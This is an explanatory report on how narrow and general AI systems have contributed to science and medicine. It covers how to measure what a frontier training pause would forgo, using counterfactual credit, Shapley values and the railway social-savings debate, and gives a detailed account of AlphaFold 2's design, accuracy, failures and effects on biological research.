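# Scientific and medical advances from narrow and general AI systems, and what a frontier pause would forgo

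## What are narrow and general AI systems, and what is a frontier pause?

Two kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) system have contributed to science and medicine. Narrow systems, the older kind, are built for a single job, such as forecasting next week's weather. Another example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and for which Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. General systems, the newer kind, include models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and can attempt almost any task that a person can put into words. They now write mathematical proofs, design proteins and operate narrow systems.

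The distinction matters for policy because several groups want governments to stop the training of more powerful general models for at least some years, but mostly hope to leave single-purpose systems alone. How much science and medicine would lose from a pause therefore depends on which kind of system has produced the advances so far, and on how good the evidence is that those advances have helped anyone.

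### How developers make and run a model

An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions. A modern AI system is mostly a neural network, a mathematical structure containing millions to trillions of numbers called weights. Software sets the weights automatically in a process called *training*. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), a long essay against building superhuman general AI, explains that the software scores the network's output on a task, slightly adjusts the weights to improve the score, and repeats this a huge number of times. If the task is to label photographs, the score rises as the network gives more probability to the correct label.

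General models are trained in two main stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to process billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. In post-training, developers refine the model with more selective data or reward it for good answers. A *foundation model* has had broad pre-training of this kind, and developers can adapt it to many uses.

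*Inference* means running a trained model, with its weights fixed, to answer a question. For most of the past decade, progress came from larger training runs. More recently, developers have gained a good deal by letting models compute for longer during inference and write out intermediate steps before they answer. The same trained model can therefore do better on a hard scientific problem if its user pays for more inference.

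*Training compute* is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second, usually written FLOP/s, measures hardware speed.) Aguirre put the leading general models of early 2025 at about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Everyone on Earth, doing one calculation every five seconds nonstop, would need around a billion years to do that many. More compute generally produces a more capable model, but the amount needed to reach a given capability keeps falling as algorithms and data improve.

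An *agent* is a model that takes actions towards a goal, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Developers turn a model into an agent with *scaffolding*, ordinary software that gives it memory, lets it work through many steps and connects it to tools such as a web browser. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, an essay on agents in science, the tools include scientific software and specialised AI models. Because agents can use specialised models as tools, the line between narrow and general systems is hard to draw.

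### Four classes of system

A *narrow system* learns from data in one domain and does one task or a small family of tasks. AlphaFold 2, the standard example, takes a protein's sequence of building blocks and returns a three-dimensional structure. Aguirre recognises narrow AI by its predictable scope, and points out that a top chess program will play moves no person could foresee but will only ever play chess.

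A *domain foundation model* is a large model trained broadly within one field. Protein language models, for example, learn from protein sequences roughly as a chatbot learns from text, and biologists can then use them for several tasks. "Large" is relative. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes MSAPairformer, a protein language model with only 111 million parameters that outperformed the previous leading methods on ProteinGym, a standard test in the field. A genomics model with 200 million parameters likewise beat one with 40 billion. Domain foundation models count as narrow here, but they are tallied separately because one could reasonably classify them as general.

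A *general model*, such as GPT-6, has learned from text, code and other data across many fields. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models had used reasoning and code to design protein structures and sequences, and that laboratory tests had found evidence of binding across five targets. Some people object that a language model is narrow too, because in pre-training it learns only to predict the next word. Aguirre replies that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the result is a general system anyway. That seems right, and it suggests looking at what the finished system can do rather than at how it was trained.

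The fourth class is the *hybrid system*, a general model that reaches its result by running narrow systems, simulators or other specialised software. For example, Google's Gemini for Science includes a bundle called Science Skills, which connects an agent to more than 30 life-science databases and tools, including the AlphaFold Database of predicted protein structures and AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. A researcher can ask the agent for a structural or genomic analysis, which it performs with these tools. A system counts as a hybrid only if the software the general model runs contains specialised knowledge, so a model that writes a few lines of ordinary code to do arithmetic is still a general model.

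Not everyone classifies AI systems this way. Bengio and colleagues list AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, and Evo 2, a model of DNA, as general-purpose AI because users can adapt a structure predictor to related tasks, such as finding where a small molecule binds or designing ring-shaped peptides. Aguirre classifies AlphaFold as narrow AI. The broader usage may suit a review of risks, where it helps to know how many things a biological tool could do. It is poorly suited to assessing what a halt would forgo, because AlphaFold 3 cannot be adapted to read a paper or write a proof, and the halt is aimed at models that can. Under the four-class scheme, AlphaFold 3 is a narrow system and Evo 2 is a domain foundation model.

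Many advances involve more than one system, so this report classifies each advance by the system that produced the decisive step and names any other system that step depended on. The decisive step is the one that supplied what was new, such as a previously unknown structure or argument.

Specialised language models are hard to classify. A theorem prover such as the one in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) is built on a general language model but does only one job, writing proofs that a computer can check. It counts as narrow, with the underlying language model named as a dependency.

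GPT-Rosalind-5.5 counts as a general model because its extra training added to its range of abilities without shrinking it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the document of test results released with the model, describes it as GPT-5.5 with further training on life-science data and reports that its abilities outside biology are comparable to those of GPT-5.5.

One of OpenAI's tests of that model shows why the second half of the rule is there. The testers gave it sets of five candidate proteins, all designed to stick to the same spot on a target. AlphaFold 2 had given every candidate a confidence score of at least 0.8, so on the narrow system's evidence all five looked like good binders. Experiments had shown that only one of them was. The model received predicted structures, a computer and a browser, and had to work out which candidates would really bind, without being told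 how many did. When it chooses correctly, the decisive step is the general model's. But the choice starts from AlphaFold 2's shortlist, and an entry reading "general model" and nothing more would hide that. (The series has since moved on, with OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) appearing in October.)

### A ladder of evidence

Four of the five proteins in each of those sets had an excellent computed score but did not work. OpenAI chose the sets to be hard, so this proportion is weak evidence of how often high-scoring proteins fail in general. Still, a high score does not guarantee a working molecule, and there are similar gaps at later stages. It helps to sort evidence into four levels: benchmark results, laboratory confirmation, use in practice and outcome evidence.

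A *benchmark result* is a score on a fixed set of problems with known answers. Benchmarks are inexpensive to run and make systems easy to compare. For instance, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on a private OpenAI test about how changes to a laboratory protocol affect the experiment, against 55.8% for GPT-5.5. But benchmarks tend to overstate how useful a system is in practice. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between performance on tests and usefulness in the world, which they attribute to outdated tests, test questions that leaked into the training data, and a focus on a narrow set of tasks. Simulated consultations also belong in this category because no patient is treated, even when a model diagnoses more accurately than physicians.

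*Laboratory confirmation* means that somebody made the thing, or ran the experiment, and it worked. Even enthusiasts agree that it is needed. Manyika (2026), a senior Google executive with research teams in the field, writes in *Introductory Notes* to an issue of the journal *Dædalus* on AI and science that the field's announced advances include contested results, outright failures, and computer-simulated breakthroughs that failed to match reality. The figure to look for on this rung is the *hit rate*, the share of laboratory-tested designs that show the desired effect. GPT-6's binding proteins have reached this rung, but they are a long way from being medicines, since a drug has to do much more than bind to its target.

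Mathematicians establish results by proof rather than experiment, and software can now check the proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains how this works in Lean, a formal language for proofs. Lean represents a mathematical statement as a type, which in programming is a category of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A language model suggests each next step based on what remains to be proved. Lean turns the completed steps into a full proof object, and a trusted core program, the kernel, checks that the object has the type that represents the statement. Bad suggestions from the model don't make the result less reliable, because the kernel accepts only valid proofs.

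*Use in practice* means that people other than the developers rely on the system in their own work. Manyika reports that more than 3.3 million scientists in over 190 countries have used AlphaFold's predicted structures. This is strong evidence that researchers find the structures useful, but it doesn't show whether any patient is better off. Publication counts have the same limitation. Manyika cites an analysis by Qianyue Hao and colleagues of more than forty million papers. In it, researchers who used AI published three times as much as others and received five times the citations, while the range of questions under study narrowed. Wide use also doesn't guarantee that a system passed the lower rungs, since people can adopt a tool based on its test scores alone.

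*Outcome evidence* is evidence that people's health, safety or income improved. There is much less of it, partly because it takes so long to arrive. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* discusses a study of AlphaFold 2's effects on later innovation. It suggests that five years may be too short to observe applications, and that AlphaFold 2 covers only a narrow slice of the research and development that leads to a product. Clinical trials can produce outcome evidence sooner, depending on what they measure. Manyika mentions trials, discussed by the physician Eric Topol, in which AI improved the detection of breast cancer. Finding more cancers is close to a health outcome, such as fewer deaths, but isn't one itself.

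Outcome evidence also takes years to gather, which biases comparisons between narrow and general systems in favor of older ones. AlphaFold 2 has had several years to show clinical results, while GPT-6 has had months. We can therefore infer little about what a recent general model will eventually deliver from its lack of outcome evidence.

### What a frontier pause is

A *frontier pause* is an agreed or imposed halt to training general models beyond a set limit, with existing models still in use unless a proposal also restricts them. The limit is usually an amount of training compute. In the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, outright ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would work by restricting access to the necessary chips or by controlling how large data centres may use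 them. The motive is usually fear of what more capable systems could do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt that could last decades, because they think AI far more capable than people would probably escape human control and could cause human extinction. They make exceptions for application-specific AI such as self-driving cars, and they concede that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities". How much it forgoes depends heavily on how much of the benefit comes from the narrow systems it spares.

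Aguirre argues that AI tools can deliver the beneficial technologies people hope for from superhuman general AI. His "Tool AI" combines narrow AI with general models of roughly human ability, so he is not claiming that narrow systems alone would be enough. Hybrids also make the loss from a pause harder to estimate. If a pause spared narrow systems, the specialised programs inside a hybrid could keep improving while the general model that runs them stayed near its present level, apart from what users could gain through longer inference and better scaffolding. Today's general models would remain available, so a pause would forgo only what their successors would have added to past discoveries.

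## How can an advance be credited to one AI system?

Knowing which system took the decisive step in an advance doesn't settle how much that system added. A model may supply the one new idea in a proof that a rival team would have finished a month later. To measure a contribution, economists compare the actual world with one that is the same except that the system is missing. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, an essay on sharing out credit among charities and donors, writes this as a subtraction:

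*counterfactual contribution = value with the system − value without it*

The difficulty lies entirely in estimating what people would have done without the system, because nobody can observe that. Suppose a laboratory uses a new model to screen compounds and finds 12 promising ones in a year. If the laboratory would otherwise have found 9 with older software, the model contributed 3. If it would have found 2 with no software, the model contributed 10. Both subtractions are correct, so a figure for an AI system's contribution means little without a stated alternative.

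### When others would have got there later

Someone else would eventually have made many of the discoveries that come from AI systems. In those cases the system makes the discovery happen sooner, so its credit is the yearly benefit multiplied by the number of years gained.

If an AI system finds a drug in 2027 that chemists working without it would have found in 2031, its credit is the lives saved by having the drug four years earlier. For a drug that saves 2,000 lives a year, that is 8,000 lives. Doctors might prescribe the drug for forty years before something better replaces it, and save 80,000 people with it, but 72,000 of those would have lived anyway. Delays after the discovery can reduce the credit. If the drug has to wait for a trial site that would not have opened before 2029 in any case, patients gain only two years, and the credit falls to 4,000 lives.

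Nobody knows when others would have made the same discovery, so we can only estimate probabilities. In *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of research on duplicated discoveries, Clancy calculates that if there is a 10% chance each year that someone else makes the discovery, there is a 12% chance that nobody else will have made it after twenty years. If the yearly chance is 2–3%, which Clancy thinks is about right or even generous for an ordinary paper, it is more likely than not that nobody else will have made it by then. With a constant yearly chance, the average wait is one divided by that chance, or ten years at 10% and forty years at 2.5%. A disagreement over a few percentage points can therefore change the credit as much as fourfold.

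### Why shares fail for complements

Suppose a laboratory gets 10 useful results a year by using a narrow tool and a general model together. The tool alone would yield 6, and the model alone would yield 1.

Removing the tool would leave the laboratory with 1 of its 10 results, a loss of 9, and removing the model would leave it with 6, a loss of 4. These losses add up to 13, which is more than the total, because the tool and the model are *complements*. Together they produce 10 results, but the results each would produce alone add up to only 7. The other 3 require both, so they are counted in both losses. The tool's developer could truthfully say that 90% of the results depended on the tool, and the model's developer could truthfully say that 40% depended on the model.

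When two contributors can replace each other, the sum of their counterfactual contributions is too low. Sempere's example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each invented. If either man had not invented it, the other still would have, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero, even though calculus is enormously valuable.

Complements are probably the normal case in research. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, model scientific productivity as the product of four numbers, one each for generating questions, generating ideas, designing experiments or candidates, and testing. If a general model doubles productivity in generating ideas and a narrow tool doubles it in design, either one alone doubles the total, and together they quadruple it. Poor testing lowers the total however good the ideas are. In a model like this, there is no natural way to say what percentage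 of the output belongs to each stage, just as there is no natural way to say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

If someone insists on shares, the best-known rule for producing them is the *Shapley value*. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley defined it for groups of players who can gain by cooperating, and Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives a convenient way to calculate it. Imagine the players arriving in a random order, with every order equally likely. Each player adds something to what those already present could achieve, and the player's value is the average of that addition over all the orders. For the tool and the model there are only two orders:

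| Order of arrival | Tool adds | Model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, then model | 6 | 4 |
| Model, then tool | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The values now sum to 10. Each system gets what it could do alone plus half of the extra 3. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the values sum to the total, interchangeable players get equal values, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's value in two games combined is the sum of its values in each.

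The answer still depends on how one counts the players. Sempere imagines a charity whose reminders lead another 500,000 people to use a government's vaccination programme. If the government counts as one player, the charity gets credit for 250,000 of them. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000, although everyone has done the same things. Similarly, a general model's share of the credit for a hybrid AI system's work would depend on whether one counts the scaffolding, the language model, the structure predictor and the protein database behind the predictor as four players or as two.

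### What a pause takes away

A government considering a frontier pause needs to know how much the next model would add to the narrow tool and today's general model. Both already exist, so the next model can only arrive after them, and the government doesn't need to divide credit for past results fairly.

Suppose that the general model in the example is a new one, which a pause would prevent, and that the tool combined with today's model yields 8. The pause then forgoes 10 − 8, or 2. The earlier figure of 4 is too high because it compares the new model with having no general model. The Shapley value of 2.5 is close to 2, but it is also the wrong measure. It is the new model's fair share of the joint result, and it doesn't account for the older model, which could do most of the same work.

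Another of Shapley's examples shows more plainly how credit differs from loss. One person owns a right glove, two people own a left glove each, and a pair sells for a dollar. The right glove's owner has a value of about 67 cents, and each of the others about 17 cents. Yet if one left glove disappears, the group as a whole loses nothing, because the other left glove completes the pair. An existing model that can do a newer model's job is like the spare left glove.

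The loss of 2 could shrink or grow during the pause. Users might get more out of today's model with better scaffolding or longer inference, and if that raised its yield with the tool to 9, the loss would fall to 1. Better narrow tools could increase the loss. If an improved tool yielded 12 with today's model and would have yielded 16 with the new one, the laboratory would be doing better than it ever did before the pause, but the loss would be 4. Exempting narrow systems from the pause lets progress continue, but where narrow and general systems are complements, it can also make the missing general model more valuable. The total loss also depends on the length of the pause, since a gap of this kind recurs every year until the new model arrives.

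### The railway precedent

Economic historians had this argument about railways in the 1960s. Most had assumed that railways were indispensable to American growth, partly because they were everywhere. Robert Fogel, in *Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962), accepted that railways had decisively beaten canals and rivers for freight, but denied that this proved them valuable. Leunig (2010) explains in *Social savings*, a survey of the debate, that a railway very slightly cheaper than a canal, and otherwise the same, would have taken all the traffic while adding very little.

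Fogel's measure was the *social saving*, the extra amount that society would have had to pay to do the same things without the innovation:

*social saving = (old cost per unit − new cost per unit) × quantity after the innovation*

If a million people get something for $8 that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. The estimate depends heavily on which old method is used for comparison. The railways' saving came to more than a third of national income in 1890 if wagons were the only alternative, but the saving on farm goods shipped between regions was about 1% when the alternative was canals. In a 1964 book, Fogel even planned 37 additional canals, totaling 5,000 miles, that he thought would have covered their costs in a country without railways. His upper estimate of the saving for all freight was 4.7% of gross national product in 1890.

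The economic historian Lance Davis, in a review essay on the book, restated its conclusion as a delay. He wrote that without railways, Americans would have reached the income per head of 1 January 1890 by 31 March of that year. Three months looks too short for the upper estimate of 4.7%, because an economy growing at 4% a year makes up only about 1% in that time and needs more than a year to make up 4.7%. But measuring the delay is the right approach, and the timing calculation is the same as for the imaginary drug.

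Leunig also cites Albert Fishlow's similar study of earlier American railways. Fishlow found that the trunk lines carried a large proportion of the traffic but accounted for only 8% of the social saving, because they mostly ran where there were good canals. The valuable lines were those that replaced wagons. Similarly, AlphaFold's contribution depends on how many of its millions of users would otherwise have had a good alternative and how many would have had only a much worse one.

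The main objection to Fogel is that he counted only the savings on transport. Paul David argued in 1969 that cheap transport also lets other industries grow and cut their costs, and suggested that the full benefit might be ten times the social saving. Leunig notes that David named no such industries. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) quantify a related argument in *Growth Off the Rails*. Using census data, they find that manufacturers in a typical county spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of revenue. They take the gap as a sign that markups, scarce credit and other distortions were keeping production too low. So when a railway arrived and a factory expanded, the extra output was worth more than the extra inputs cost, and the social saving does not include that difference.

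Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate this indirect loss at 5.5% of national productivity in 1890 if the population had been the same without railways. Adding 2.7%, their figure for Fogel's direct loss, makes the total about three times the direct loss alone. If fewer people would have settled in the United States without railways, the estimated productivity loss rises to 27%. Canals would have helped little, since Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation*, a lecture on this work, gives a loss of 24% even with Fogel's proposed network in place. I would not compare the 27% directly with Fogel's 4.7%, because it assumes that the country would have had fewer workers but that they would have been just as well off. Much of the 27% therefore reflects a smaller economy rather than poorer people.

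Social savings can also overstate the gain, because the formula assumes that people would have bought just as much at the old price. Leunig calculates that when a price falls to a tenth of its old level, and demand responds in proportion, the true gain to consumers is only 26% of the social saving. This is a serious problem for AI, which can make some scientific products almost free. Valuing every predicted protein structure at the price of determining it in a laboratory would give an enormous sum, but nobody would have paid for most of that laboratory work. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's objection matters more where a tool leads to research that would not otherwise have happened, since research often benefits people other than those who pay for it.

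### Estimating the world without the system

The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the system. With enough participants, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so a difference in results is due to the system. But the trial measures the system against whatever the control group has. To estimate what a pause would forgo, the control group should have today's general model rather than no AI. Trials also take time, and the model may be obsolete when the results arrive. They suit repeated tasks, such as reading scans, much better than discoveries that happen once.

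When researchers can't randomise who uses a system, they can match its users with similar non-users and subtract the change among non-users from the change among users. This method is called *difference-in-differences*, and studies of AlphaFold 2's impact rely on comparisons of this kind. If laboratories with a new tool go from 10 results a year to 16, while matched laboratories without it go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is 6 − 2, or 4 results a year. That estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, and early adopters may already have been improving faster.

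The estimate can also be wrong if the tool affects laboratories that don't use it. Suppose every laboratory would have reached 13 without the tool, but those that adopted it hired good people away from the others. The adopters gained 3 and the others lost 1, so the net gain for each pair of one adopter and one non-adopter was 2. The method gives 4, because it compares 16 with 12. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck point out that the growing rail network may have affected every county, directly or indirectly, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Hornbeck and Rotemberg needed a model of the whole economy to estimate a national total from differences between counties. General AI models raise the same problem, because anyone with a browser can use them and few laboratories are unaffected.

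For a hybrid system, engineers can remove one component and run the tests again. This is quick and cheap, and it gives the figures of 9 and 4 in the example directly. It doesn't give shares, for the reason already explained, and it tends to exaggerate the loss, because engineers who knew they would never have the component would build the rest differently. Fogel's work suggests how much such adaptation can matter. By Davis's account, allowing for extra canals and better roads cut one of Fogel's estimates for farm trade within regions from 2.8% of GNP to 1.2%.

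The best clue to whether a discovery depended on its discoverer is often whether somebody else made it at about the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton made the classic study of such *multiples*. His *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) argues that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. A list from 1922 already had some 150 cases. Merton had gone further in 1961, writing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog). On this view, when a discovery has only one discoverer, it is usually because rivals stopped when they heard the news. The historian John Hedley Brooke notes in the London Review of Books that Merton took scientists' anxiety about being first as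 evidence for this view, since it suggests that they expect to be beaten.

Measured rates of duplicate discovery don't support a view as general as Merton's, which implies that almost any discoverer, human or artificial, brings an advance forward by a few years at most. Clancy points out that a list of independent duplicate discoveries proves only that they happen. In structural biology, where a central databank records finished work before publication, two or more teams independently reached the structure of about 2.9% of proteins. The rate among American patents was around 0.02%. Important work is duplicated more often, and Clancy concludes that the central discoveries of science would probably be made without any particular discoverer, while more minor ones might not be. Even experts can wait a long time for help with a problem, however. When the Cold War ended, the Harvard mathematician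 Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for twenty years to a Soviet colleague, and found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

Merton cautioned in 1963 that multiple independent discoveries don't show how many scientists must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely, because we see those who succeeded but usually not how many others tried and failed. He also thought that a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, each of whom would eventually have made one of the genius's discoveries. This may also describe a general model that produces results in many fields. Other people might have produced each result without the model, but they would have had to leave other work to produce them all.

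AI adds a difficulty that Merton didn't have to consider. Two teams that reach the same result with the same model are not independent, so their agreement is weak evidence of how long people would have taken without it. Rivals may also drop a problem because they expect a model to solve it soon, which makes the model look harder to replace than it was.

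## What has protein structure prediction delivered?

Economists have applied several of these methods to AlphaFold 2. They agree that biologists rely on its predictions but disagree about whether the predictions have drawn research towards unfamiliar proteins. None of their studies measures patients' health.

### The folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. A typical chain has several hundred amino acids and folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape is much harder. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that one structure can take months or years of laboratory work and cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, researchers have published around 130,000 unique structures,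 which cover less than 0.1% of the proteins with known sequences.

Calculating a protein's shape by brute force is infeasible. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible arrangements, and a computer that tried 10^13 of them every second would need far longer than the age of the universe. Even a shortlist of candidates would not be enough, because no available formula can reliably distinguish the right shape from wrong ones that score almost as well (Mohnen and Gans, 2026, *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*).

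By around 2010, researchers had begun to look for clues to protein structure in evolution, according to *Starting at Go*, an article on machine learning in structure prediction. Different species carry slightly different versions of the same protein. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one tends to go with a change in the other, since otherwise they might no longer fit together. Positions that vary together across many species are therefore probably close in space, even if far apart along the chain.

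### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts with the target protein's sequence and searches databases for evolutionarily related sequences. Software lines these up in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The system can also use the known structure of a similar protein, but it does nearly as well without one. It depends much more on the related sequences, and its predictions are less reliable for proteins that have few of them.

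A second table, the pair representation, has a cell for every pair of amino acids in the target. For a protein with 300 amino acids, the table has 90,000 cells, each containing a list of numbers that encodes how the two amino acids relate.

Both tables then pass through the Evoformer, a stack of 48 processing blocks described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). In each block, the network uses the alignment to update the pair table, so evidence that two columns vary together changes the cell for that pair. The pair table in turn affects how the network reads the alignment. Each block also pushes the pair table towards distances that are geometrically possible. If one amino acid is close to a second, and the second is close to a third, the first and third cannot be far apart, so the network updates each pair using the other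 two sides of the triangles it belongs to.

Much of this work uses *attention*, a technique that AlphaFold's developers borrowed from language modelling. For each item in its input, the network calculates how relevant every other item is, then mixes in information from the others in proportion. This lets a language model connect a pronoun with a noun many words earlier, and it lets AlphaFold relate amino acids 200 places apart in the chain as easily as neighbours. The developers also took a training exercise from the language model BERT, which learned to fill in missing words. They hid or altered some amino acids in the alignment and trained the network to restore them.

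The structure module converts the tables into positions in space. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid triangle that can move and rotate freely. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and a sequence of eight blocks moves them into place, according to *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*. The network often breaks the chain along the way, which lets it adjust every part of the protein at once. It also predicts the angles of the side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the protein's backbone.

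The next step is *recycling*, in which the network takes its own output as input and runs again. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review of methods for modelling smell and taste receptors, says there are three cycles. Some proteins hardly need recycling. When Jumper's team followed two predictions through the network, one protein had the right structure early on, while the other changed shape several times and needed nearly the whole process.

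AlphaFold 2 gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how accurately it has placed that part of the protein. When the score is above 90, both the backbone and the side chains are usually reliable. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is usually right. A score below 50 often means that this stretch of the protein has no fixed shape.

The network learned to do all this from experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The developers then used a trained version to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new network on those predictions and the experimental structures.

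### Accuracy and the public database

The main test of structure prediction is CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Teams predict structures that experimenters have determined but not yet released, so the answers cannot have leaked into the training data. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a method places close enough to their true positions, and assessors treated 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. Hill and Stein report that winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 through 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 at CASP14 in 2020.

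AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of the backbone at CASP was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 protein chains that entered the archive after the model's training data ended and had no close match in that data. The median error was 1.46 ångströms. This is good evidence that the CASP result was not a fluke, although the developers ran the second test themselves.

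Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 in July 2021, along with a free database of about 365,000 predicted structures, including almost every human protein. A year later the database had more than 200 million structures, covering nearly every protein known at the time. The database mattered more to most biologists than the code did, because they could look up a structure without running the software.

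### AlphaFold 3 and ESMFold2

AlphaFold 2 mainly predicts the shape of a single protein chain, but proteins work by interacting with other molecules. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the joint structure of proteins with DNA, RNA, ions, and small molecules such as drugs. It was less open than AlphaFold 2 at first. Mohnen and Gans note that DeepMind released it through a restricted server for non-commercial use.

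In May, Biohub (2026), a non-profit research institute created by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released ESMFold2, which predicts three-dimensional protein structures using evolutionary information from a protein language model called ESMC. ESMC learned this information by predicting amino acids in about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Under the four-class scheme, ESMC is a domain foundation model and ESMFold2 is a narrow system. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) credit the original ESMFold, which predicted structures from single sequences, with large gains in speed.

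Biohub's new ESM Atlas contains 6.8 billion sequences and 1.1 billion predicted structures, over five times as many structures as the AlphaFold database held in 2022. Many come from microbes in soil and seawater that biologists have barely studied. In *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026), the computational biologist Martin Steinegger says his biggest question is how well ESMFold2 predicts proteins very different from known ones, because his team found that the first ESMFold was not especially good at this. An atlas would be most useful for those proteins. Another biologist, Sergey Ovchinnikov, sees the atlas as a supplement to AlphaFold's database, not a replacement.

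Biohub reports that ESMFold2 beats AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins fit together, though it did not directly compare ESMFold2 with some strong open-source rivals. Biohub also used ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36–88% of the compact designs worked, depending on the target, as did 15–29% of the designs based on antibodies. For one target, the designed proteins restored immune-cell signalling in the laboratory.

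### Where the predictions fail

AlphaFold usually predicts one shape per protein, but real proteins move, and some change their fold completely. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested several versions of AlphaFold 2, along with AlphaFold 3, on 92 proteins known to have two distinct folds. All the methods combined produced more than 280,000 predictions, which included both folds for only 32 of the proteins (35%). AlphaFold 3 alone predicted both folds for 7 proteins.

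This was an easy version of the test, because both folds of most of these proteins were probably in the training data. On seven fold-switching proteins that AlphaFold had not seen, the team generated about 280,000 more predictions and found both folds for only one protein. They concluded that some of the earlier successes came from memorised structures. AlphaFold's confidence scores didn't help identify the correct predictions. With the most successful method, about 30% of all predictions matched neither known fold, compared with nearly 70% of the most confident predictions.

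Fold-switching proteins are an extreme case. The confidence scores are much more reliable for ordinary proteins, but still not perfect. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predictions with experiments and found that around 10% of the amino acids with very high confidence scores were in the wrong place, according to Hill and Stein. Such an error may not matter to someone who wants a protein's general shape, but it could mislead a chemist designing a drug to fit a small pocket. Experiments can also show what shape a protein takes when it binds a particular drug or when conditions in the cell change.

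### What biologists did with the structures

Hill and Stein found that the number of new experimental structures stayed almost the same after July 2021 and that scientists kept starting new projects. This suggests that predictions are not a full substitute for experiments, since laboratories would otherwise have begun to do fewer experiments.

AlphaFold made it easier to determine some protein structures by experiment. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, the measurements lack part of the information needed to reconstruct a protein. Researchers usually supply it by starting from the structure of a similar protein, which is called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, they used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar known structure than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was below ten points. More than half of the researchers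 who used molecular replacement on such proteins and named their starting structure had started from an AlphaFold prediction.

Hill and Stein also looked at research that uses protein structures. Only about 8% of the half a million well-documented proteins they began with had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. Predictions added little for these proteins, so they serve as a comparison group for the rest. Using difference-in-differences, Hill and Stein found that the number of papers on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to papers on solved ones, and by 35–40% by 2024. Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, used AlphaFold to study how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. The team already knew of an essential protein on the egg. AlphaFold's structure for a little-known protein, Tmem81, led the team to suspect that it joined two other sperm proteins to recognise the egg,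 and experiments supported the idea.

The increase is relative, so part of it may come from biologists moving work away from proteins with solved structures. But it suggests that attention shifted towards less familiar proteins.

Mohnen and Gans find nearly the opposite for experiments. They measured how much of each protein AlphaFold 2 had predicted with confidence, and compared changes in experimental work across about 530,000 proteins. Going from no confident coverage to full coverage raised the number of new structures by 41%. Almost all of the increase came from proteins that already had a structure, for which new structures rose by 64%. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not rise, and these were more often close relatives of proteins already solved. Structures with a completely new fold fell by 62%, but new shapes of familiar proteins, which AlphaFold predicts poorly,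 became more common.

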